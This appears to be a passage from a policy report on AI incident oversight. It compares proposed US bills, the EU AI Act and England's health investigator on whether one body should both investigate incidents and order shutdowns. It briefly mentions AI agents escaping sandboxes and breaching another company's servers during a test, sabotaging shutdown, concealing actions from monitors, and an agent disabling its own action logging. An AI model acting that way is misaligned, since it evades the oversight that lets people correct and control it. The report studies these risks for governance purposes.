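Establishing an agency in law does not fully protect its independence, though. Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, an independent agency. In early 2025, President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. That March he also dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The commission's enforcement power did not protect them, and such power may give a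 president or a large company more reason to want control of an agency. They would have a strong incentive to control an AI body that both investigated incidents and could shut down very profitable products.

### Publicity as a substitute for power

Defenders of investigators without enforcement power answer that publicity can make people act. TribLive reported that companies tend to adopt the CSB's guidance even though the board cannot enforce it. The Cyber Safety Review Board is a stronger example. In April 2024 it published a severe report on the Microsoft breach, which it called preventable and blamed on the company's inadequate security culture. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security, which the board had no power to require. Microsoft was also facing angry customers, many of them in government, so the report was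 probably not the only reason.

Publicity was less effective in the case of the DC-10. The NTSB's recommendations, published in July 1972, made it public that a worker could force the plane's door shut without locking it. But nobody had died at Windsor, and 20 months of publicity did not produce an order. After 346 people died, the FAA acted in three days. Publicity seems to work best when the public is already alarmed, which is often too late to protect the people in the first serious accident.

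Publishing the details of an AI incident can also create new risks. A worker who reads that a cargo door can look locked when it is not can check the door more carefully. A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its sandbox might help other developers improve their sandboxes, but it could also show an attacker or another agent how to repeat the escape. An investigator that can only apply pressure by publishing would have to either withhold details, which weakens its case for a shutdown, or reveal them while the system is still running. If it could order a temporary stop, it could have the system switched off before publishing.

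## Which AI proposals combine the two jobs, and which divide them?

Members of Congress have written bills for both arrangements. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate an AI incident and then order the company to switch the system off. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a board that investigates but has no part in enforcement. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would have NIST study the causes of incidents and the Attorney General enforce a separate rule about releasing new models.

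Three more bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None of the six bills was law in early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, gives the European Commission both jobs for the most capable general-purpose models.

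| Proposal or law | Who investigates or tests | Who can order a stop | Who reviews the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Markey's bill | Independent five-member board | Nobody | No order to review |
| Warner's bill | NIST, using voluntary reports | Nobody, if the reason is an incident | No order to review |
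| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Department of Commerce | Federal courts by default |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Department of Commerce | Federal courts by default |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Federal courts by default |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, which an expert panel can alert | European Commission | EU Court of Justice |

"By default" means that a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final order in court, even if the law authorizing the order doesn't specify who reviews it.

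### One incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company running the system must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A "covered incident" is any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

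- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires any harm, so the Secretary could order a stop over an incident that hurt nobody.

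Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent that schedules repairs for a power company switches off the tool that records its actions. The developer notices on 10 March and has until 25 March to report it to the Secretary, who acts through the head of CISA. The Secretary can subpoena documents and testimony and open an investigation, but can order a stop before finishing or even starting one. To order a stop, the Secretary only has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred.

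The bill requires a finding that something happened, but it doesn't require anyone to establish the cause, before the order or afterwards. This makes sense in an emergency, but the department would have an investigator's powers without an investigator's main duty. Once the system was off, officials might have little reason to keep looking for the cause.

On 28 March the Secretary makes the finding and orders the developer to shut the model down. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so suspending a single account might sometimes be enough. The developer must preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the records of its operation, which a later investigation would need as evidence. It must also warn users and confirm that it has complied, and the department then checks, for example by inspecting the site. Defying the order could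 cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the developer asks on 30 March, the Secretary has until 4 April to decide. If the Secretary does not reply by then, the request is denied. The developer can also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit until 27 May, 60 days after the order.

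A quick reconsideration could correct a simple mistake, such as an order that named the wrong model or cut off a hospital. But it protects poorly against defensive bias, because the reviewing official made the finding only days before and can uphold it by doing nothing. The court is a much better but slower check. The bill also has no test for lifting an order and, unlike the law on the EPA's emergency orders, sets no expiry date.

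The bill has even weaker safeguards against wrongly leaving a system running. Only a company that has received an order can ask for a review. The Secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order, but not after deciding against one. The non-public information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom of information laws. If the department had read the developer's report on 25 March and done nothing, the power company's customers might never have learned that the department had made a decision.

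The department would not approve models before release, so it would have fewer clearances to defend than a licensing agency. But it would write the rules on how companies must be able to shut their systems down. If a model then resisted a shutdown, the department would be in charge of the investigation, and to investigate properly it would have to examine whether its own rules were good enough.

### Incidents that begin in a test

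Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The Act has an exclusion for testing, however, and might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The same exclusion appears in a print of the bill dated 13 July, before the public knew of the breach, so the sponsors probably did not have a case like this in mind when they drafted the bill.

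The breach would arguably count anyway, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that is attacking another company's servers has left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The company must also be offering the system to others and earning money from it, and OpenAI was doing neither with the prototype behind most of the agents.

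The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and if every success counted as a covered incident, companies would have to report a great many incidents or test less. Congress could still avoid this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside a test.

The Department of Homeland Security could fix part of the problem itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, so it could try to include unreleased models. It has no similar power over the definition of a covered incident, so the exclusion for tests would remain until Congress changed it.

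In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Markey's board

Johnson reported that the president would appoint the five members of Markey's board to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to the same party. The NTSB has the same number of members, term length and party limit. Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, Markey's board could subpoena witnesses, and it would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

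Under the bill, the board would "operate independently from regulatory review and enforcement actions" and would not assign legal fault or liability. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and also near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. That scope is narrower than AI incidents in general. For example, when Anthropic's model filed 20 stray visa applications, it did not hack anything, so the board might have had no reason to investigate even though the forms went to a federal agency.

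The board would also examine gaps in federal regulatory oversight. This is its most useful power against defensive bias, because it could ask why a regulator left a system running after reading the company's report. Under the Kill Switch Act, nobody has that task unless Congress chooses to take it up.

A possible weakness is that the board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would become the AI regulator under three of the other bills. This is a much looser tie than the NTSB had when it was part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress's reasons for taking the NTSB out of that department would apply here too.

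Markey's bill provides only for investigation, so someone else would have to order a stop. Congress could provide for that by also passing the Kill Switch Act. The Department of Homeland Security would then investigate quickly so that it could act, while the board took longer to explain what had happened, much as the FAA and the NTSB divide the work now. But Markey wrote his bill to address models that escape their sandboxes, and the Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. After another escape like the one in July, the board might explain what had happened while no federal official clearly had the power to stop it.

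In November 2026, amid a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed another board, which would review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If that board could only review incidents, it would need a separate enforcer as well.

### Warner's voluntary reports

Warner's bill would divide the work among more offices. Companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected AI incidents to NIST. NIST's director would decide which incidents to include in a public database and identify their causes. Under the bill, possible causes include the AI system itself, how it was deployed, and how people operated or misused it.

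This would be useful for spotting patterns across many incidents, but it is a weak way to explain a serious one, because the director would rely mainly on what people had chosen to send in. Before publishing anything about a safety incident, the director would also have to consult the system's developer or provider, but would have no duty to consult the victim. Consultation can catch errors, but it also lets the developer argue privately for a more convenient cause.

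The same bill would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST to design technical evaluations and best practices. The board would neither investigate incidents nor enforce shutdowns. Its members would include officials and outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. It is a different body from the AI Safety Board that Warner proposed in another bill in 2026.

The bill does have an enforcer, but for a rule that would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. If a developer failed to do so, NIST would notify the Attorney General, and the developer would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning.

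The Attorney General could in effect take a model off the market because its developer skipped a required step. These provisions would not stop a developer that followed the rule from selling a model after a serious incident, and the NSA's security guidance to the developer after testing would be voluntary.

### A new regulator in the Commerce Department

The other three American bills mainly concern testing models before release. They are relevant because whoever tests or approves a model will have a stake in what an investigator later finds.

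Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues described it as a full licensing regime, in which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. They thought it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, whose independence is limited because the developers choose and pay them.

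The FRONTIER Act is less demanding than MONITOR and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on private organisations to check the developers' work. The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, would have the Department of Commerce license these verifiers, which would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would assess only the largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, called it "still a visibility bill at heart" but noted that it also included an emergency authority. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since revised it.

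Under the July text, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. A supplementary report would count, so a verifier that had missed a flaw at first would have a good reason to report it as soon as it noticed.

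After a disaster, the same rule would have the opposite effect. A verifier that admitted it had missed the flaw could lose its business, so it would be tempted to blame the developer or argue that the risk had been acceptable. The verifier would therefore be a bad choice to investigate the incident. The Department of Commerce would have a milder version of the same problem, because it had licensed the verifier and judged its methods adequate.

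### The SAFE AI Act

Of the three Commerce bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining the two jobs in one body. It is still a discussion draft, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

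That emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a danger before it caused an incident, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to find that an incident had already occurred. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use, so it could apply to a prototype like the one OpenAI never meant to release.

Evaluators who already worked in the building would have a considerable advantage after an incident because they would know the system and the staff, and might have heard in May about the notes that agents were leaving on OpenAI's server. But they would also be in daily contact with people who had every reason to reassure them. If they had tested a model and found nothing wrong, investigating that model would also mean investigating their own work. David Graham described much the same problem at the FDA.

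The bill's timetable creates a different problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but Hashim and colleagues reported that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the evaluators are among the later measures, the Secretary would have little independent evidence for deciding on emergency stops during that period, and developers would have their best chance of persuading the government that a system was safe.

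### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives both jobs to the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and a group of outsiders can also alert the office to risks. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

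The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

Like the NTSB, the panel can warn but cannot order a stop. But it cannot compel evidence as the NTSB can, and has to ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel could make a danger harder to ignore, which might have helped with Vioxx and the 737 MAX. Showing that the Commission had blamed the wrong cause would be much harder, because the panel would depend on the Commission for the evidence.

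Before the Commission asks for a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The FAA accepted a similar but non-binding offer from McDonnell Douglas in 1972. The EU's version is a clear improvement, but the developer can still propose its own remedy to the body investigating it.

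### Arguments for one body and for two

In March 2025, Alejandro Ortega proposed a single agency to deal with AI incidents that threaten national security. Developers would report incidents to the agency, which would analyse the causes and could compel developers to change their safety and security procedures. Ortega defended the design by comparing it with the rules for other dangerous activities, including nuclear power and aviation. The nuclear comparison is closer because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigates and enforces. Aviation only partly supports a combined body, because the NTSB, not the FAA, determines the cause of an accident.

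Other writers draw the opposite lesson from aviation, that investigation should be separate from enforcement. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, with the NTSB as a model of independent oversight. Wei and Heim would also divide the work, with separate systems for learning and for accountability.

These writers have partly different aims. Ortega wants to make sure that somebody acts on what an investigation finds, while Wei and Heim want to make sure that people report incidents. A combined agency with an outside reporting scheme like NASA's could satisfy both. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide the cause of a serious incident when the agency's own rules or approvals may have contributed to it. Public arguments for the bills rarely address this. For example, Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself", which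 is a good reason to have a public investigator but doesn't settle whether the same agency should also enforce shutdowns.

Adding an independent board would also have a drawback if the enforcer kept its own investigators. An engineer might tell Markey's board frankly why she had let a dangerous run continue, because the board does not assign fault. The Department of Homeland Security could then subpoena her and fine her employer up to $2 million a day for violating the Kill Switch Act. Unless Congress limited how the department could use her testimony to the board, her employer's lawyers would probably advise her to say as little as possible to either body.

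## Would a combined AI body lean more towards defensiveness or persuasion?

Which way a combined body leans depends mainly on what it has already decided about the system. No combined AI body has yet handled a serious incident, so the comparison below is inferred from aviation, medicine and experiments on bias and persuasion.

| The body's earlier decision | Defensive bias favours | The developer's persuasion favours |
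|---|---|---|
| It cleared the system | Keeping it running | Keeping it running |
| It shut the system down | Keeping it off | Restarting it |
| None | Neither | Keeping it running |

### After a clearance

Suppose an agency clears an AI system in June, and in September the system deletes a hospital's appointment records. The developer blames a badly worded instruction from the hospital's staff, and the AI system may offer the same explanation. If officials accept it, the developer keeps its revenue and the agency keeps its reputation, so the officials have less reason than usual to check it. The developer and the AI system don't have to be very persuasive, because the officials would like to believe them.

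A combined body is most dangerous when defensiveness and persuasion both lead it to the same mistake. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which had caused the mistake, just as either could explain why the FAA let McDonnell Douglas fix the DC-10 voluntarily. The cause matters when designing the agency, because a ban on private meetings with developers would limit persuasion but leave officials just as attached to their June decision. A new team might care less about that decision but be just as easy to persuade.

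Other pressures favor a shutdown. Patients may campaign for one, and officials whose last clearance ended in disaster may act quickly the next time, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX 9. But patients rarely have the logs, and officials feel this pressure only after a disaster has happened.

### After a shutdown

Once the agency has switched a system off, its officials' defensiveness and any case they have built in the meantime both work against the developer. The developer is losing money, so it has a strong reason to argue for a restart.

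The two pressures might cancel out, but only by luck, because neither depends on whether the system is safe. Both probably grow as the shutdown continues, since the officials have more disruption to justify and the developer has lost more money.

A repair offered by the developer may also suit both sides, because the agency can say that its order worked and the developer can have its system back. Neither then gains much from finding out that the repair is too weak. The most likely mistake after a shutdown may therefore be to restart the system without properly testing the repair. The restart is also a new clearance, which the agency will have to defend if the system misbehaves again.

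### With no earlier decision

Persuasion is the main risk when an agency has never ruled on a system. The agency can find the system dangerous without criticising itself, but it knows little about the system at this point and relies heavily on the developer to explain it. If the investigation goes on for months, case-building bias may start to push the agency towards a shutdown.

A combined body would soon have decisions of its own to protect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Department of Homeland Security would often have none when it received the first incident report about a model. But if it read that report and let the system keep running, then when a second report arrived, officials would have to ask whether they should have acted on the first.

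### How often would each arrangement fail?

A simple calculation shows when separating investigation from enforcement would help with a dangerous system that the authorities had already cleared. The probabilities are invented because nobody has measured them.

Suppose a combined body has a 0.2 probability of excusing its earlier clearance. If it avoids that mistake, the developer still has a 0.1 probability of talking it round. The probability that it leaves the system running is:

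0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

In a split, the developer has the same 0.1 probability of talking the investigator round. Otherwise the investigator publishes an adverse report, which the enforcer ignores with probability *r*. The probability of failure is:

0.1 + 0.9 × *r*

| Probability that the enforcer ignores the report (*r*) | Split fails | Combined body fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 28% |
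| 0.10 | 19% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.28 | 35.2% | 28% |

The split arrangement fails less often than the combined body only if *r*, the probability that the enforcer ignores a public report, is below 0.2, the probability that the combined body excuses itself. The combined body succeeds only if it neither excuses itself nor gives in to the developer, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9. The split succeeds only if the investigator resists the developer and the enforcer acts on the report, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − *r*). Both products include 0.9, so they are equal when *r* is 0.2.

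That is harder than it sounds, because the enforcer in a split may be the agency that cleared the system, as the FAA was with the DC-10 and the 737 MAX. It would then have the same decision to defend as a combined body, and the developer could lobby it directly. If the report did not influence the enforcer, the enforcer would fail as often as the combined body, so *r* would be 0.28 and the split would fail 35.2% of the time. Adding an investigator would make things worse because the developer would have another body to mislead. The report is worth having only if it reduces the enforcer's failure rate from 28% to below 20%.

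Recipients of NTSB recommendations have not carried out the recommended action in 18% of closed cases, but this figure is not a reliable value for *r*. Most of those recommendations did not ask anyone to shut down a profitable product, and a remedy that came too late, like the DC-10's new lock, would still count as a success.

### When the result reverses

If the combined body has no earlier clearance to defend, it fails only when the developer persuades it, which happens 10% of the time. The split fails 14.5% of the time if *r* is 0.05, and its failure rate can never be lower than 10%. So in this model, a split can reduce failures only if the combined body has an earlier clearance to defend.

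The result can also reverse if separate investigators are easier to persuade. An investigator that depends on the developer's engineers, as the NTSB depends on manufacturers, might be easier to persuade than an agency whose inspectors already know the system. Even with *r* at 0.05, separate bodies do worse than a combined one if the developer can persuade the investigator more than about 24% of the time.

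The advantage of a split also depends on how quickly the enforcer acts. Suppose a dangerous system runs for another 12 months whenever the authorities fail to stop it, and a combined body that makes the right decision stops it at once. The system then runs for an average of 3.4 months under the combined body (0.28 × 12). Under a split with *r* at 0.05, failures account for an average of 1.7 months. The split would lose its whole advantage if the enforcer took about two months longer than the combined body when it did stop the system. An enforcer that waited a year or more for a final report would do much worse than a combined body.

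The calculation assumes that the enforcer never acts without an adverse report, which inflates the split's failure rate. The FAA, for example, can ground an aircraft whatever the NTSB has found. If the enforcer caught half the dangerous systems that the investigator missed, the split's failure rate would fall from 14.5% to 9.5%.

The calculation also leaves out safe systems, so an agency that shut down everything would have a failure rate of zero even though it would do a great deal of harm.

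### England's health investigator

England moved a health investigator out of a larger body and then nearly moved it into a regulator. In 2017 the government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch inside the NHS Trust Development Authority, which supervised National Health Service hospitals. In 2023 an independent organisation, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), replaced the branch. The UK government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* had concluded that leaving the branch in place would not ensure independent investigations.

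HSSIB has about 50 staff. It can enter premises and demand documents, but it does not assign blame and cannot close a hospital. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects and rates hospitals and can shut a unit down. HSSIB is not fully independent of ministers, because the *Health and Care Act 2022* lets the Health Secretary direct how it carries out its functions, though not what a particular investigation finds.

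HSSIB can also investigate the CQC, which became important when the government tried to merge them. In 2025 a review by Penny Dash, who chairs NHS England, recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC. She counted 150 to 160 organisations working on the quality of care and thought the system was confusing. The government put the merger into its Health Bill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May, argued that investigators' recommendations would be more prominent if they came from the regulator. A later note from the department said one aim was to reduce the number of recommendations that nobody carries out.

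In terms of the calculation, ministers hoped a merger would lower *r*, while critics expected it to make the regulator more likely to excuse itself. Both could have been right, but the merger might not have lowered *r* much. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs in June 2026 that HSSIB had made only 39 recommendations, all to national bodies, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026). The CQC's authority over hospitals would give the merged body little extra influence over a government department.

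Critics also had a real example of a mistaken clearance. In the merger debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the MP Helen Morgan recalled that the CQC had rated the Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust as good while serious failings continued in its maternity care. She found it hard to imagine one part of the CQC announcing that another had got this wrong. When an MP asked Dash what would happen if the CQC were the problem, she replied, "Well, we then have to deal with that as a problem."

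Benneyworth said it would be very difficult for a directorate of the CQC to comment on the CQC's work, though she was defending an organisation that the government wanted to abolish. The CQC's own doubts are harder to dismiss, because the merger would have given it more powers. According to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC warned of a conflict of interest and had not yet found a way to resolve it completely. Its board would have been accountable for investigators whose confidential evidence it could not see, and its two arms might have ended up on opposite sides of a court case.

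Several people suggested ways to protect investigators inside the regulator. Ministers promised a separate unit with legal limits on what it could disclose to the rest of the CQC. Benneyworth preferred a unit with its own leaders, governance and identity, and said even sharing an email address with the CQC could make people less willing to talk. Morgan's party proposed an oversight committee with a majority of members from outside the CQC. Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety investigations, doubted that any legal wording could make the merger work, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

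These protections seem better suited to keeping evidence confidential than to letting investigators criticise the regulator. A separate email address might reassure a midwife, but it would not help an investigator whose budget depends on the people she is criticising. The outside committee would have helped more if it could choose its own topics and publish the results, but under the government's plan, ministers expected to choose most of the topics.

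In October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care said in an updated fact sheet that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. The critics had won the political argument, but nobody had shown that the investigators became more critical of the authorities after 2023. The department decided that the CQC should host a separate programme of maternity investigations in England, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. Researchers may get a better test by comparing how often the maternity investigators and HSSIB have criticised the CQC, allowing for the different incidents they examine.

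### Between one body and two

A combined body that excused its clearances only 5% of the time would fail 14.5% of the time, the same rate as a split in which *r* is 0.05. Congress could therefore get much of the benefit of a split by making a combined body less defensive, if it knew how. Four designs might help, although nobody seems to have tested any of them on an AI regulator.

Suppose the law lets an agency switch a system off for 30 days in an emergency. The order then ends unless officials publish findings that justify continuing it. The findings wouldn't have to explain the whole incident, but they would have to show that the danger remained and what would remove it, as the NTSB did early on for the DC-10's door.

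This would limit defensiveness after a shutdown, because officials could not keep the system off by doing nothing, as they could under the Kill Switch Act. A short stop might also help after a clearance, because officials could order one while they checked the facts, without admitting that the clearance had been a mistake.

The design is weaker against persuasion, because a developer could hand over its logs slowly and wait for the order to lapse. The law could pause the order's time limit while the developer still owed evidence, and have someone outside the agency decide whether the agency's requests were reasonable. A defensive agency could also let the order lapse quietly and return to its original decision to clear the system, so it should have to publish its reasons for letting a system restart as well as for keeping it off.

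Officials could also use measures that fall between a complete shutdown and a complete restart. The U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or return users to an earlier version. When a 30-day stop ended, officials could replace it with one of these measures while the investigation continued. This would leave them with less disruption to defend and give the developer less to gain from a rushed restart.

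One official could order shutdowns and another decide on restarts, since an official who did not order a shutdown has less reason to keep defending it. The experiment with Swedish judges supports this design, but in the experiment on a failing sales effort, a new decision-maker made little difference.

A new official is another person for the developer to persuade, and may know much less about the system. If the developer can keep applying, the risk that it misleads an official grows with each application. If it had an independent 10% chance of misleading each official, applying to three would give it a 27% chance of misleading at least one (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The law could require new evidence for each application and let the investigators answer the developer's case in writing. The law would also have to cover clearances, so that the official who approved a system did not later decide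 whether to stop it.

**Requiring a public written reply to each recommendation** is the most direct way to reduce *r*. A combined body could do this too if its investigators published their recommendations and its head had to reply. HSSIB already has a version of this requirement. Under the *Response to reports* section of the 2022 Act, each report with recommendations must set a deadline for the recipients to say in writing what they propose to do, and HSSIB may publish their replies.

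A reply can still be vague. HSSIB's *Safety management systems* recommended that the CQC make sure its assessments examined how well organisations manage safety. The CQC welcomed the opportunity "to consider how" its approach could do this, and pointed to a framework it had already written. It is hard to tell from this what the CQC was going to change. Jeremy Hunt, the former Health Secretary who set up the original investigation branch, wanted the NHS to have to answer yes or no within six months and, if it agreed to act, to say who would do so and by when.

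Six months is far too long when an AI system may still be dangerous, so an enforcer might have to reply to an urgent recommendation within days. The duty to reply would guard better against persuasion if the enforcer also had to disclose any arguments from the developer. Critics could then check those arguments, subject to limits on publishing security flaws.

Officials should know about this duty before they clear a system, since people can become more defensive if they learn only after a decision that they must account for it. The investigator also has to be selective, because an enforcer will find it harder to ignore one recommendation out of five than one out of five hundred. HSSIB has warned that health organisations receive so many recommendations, of such uneven quality, that they may not act on them.

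**Outside review of past clearances.** None of the other designs would uncover a mistaken clearance that has not yet caused an obvious incident. An outside reviewer could select some clearances at random each year, including decisions to take no action after an incident report. The reviewer would ask whether officials had good reasons at the time and whether the system still looked safe. Because most of these systems would not have caused a disaster, the reviewer would be less prone to hindsight bias than a congressional committee after a crash. The reviews would also show how often the agency had been right.

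This design addresses defensive bias most directly, because officials could not avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet about a close call. It would do less to counter persuasion if the reviewer saw only the evidence the developer originally chose. The reviewer would need to examine other logs or run tests the developer could not predict.

The reviewer would also need its own legal right to see the files, which the Kill Switch Act would keep from the public. The reviewer could publish how many clearances it had examined and how many it thought were mistaken without revealing how an AI system had escaped its controls. If it found a system was still dangerous, it would have to warn the agency privately and quickly, and the agency would then have to decide whether to reverse its clearance.
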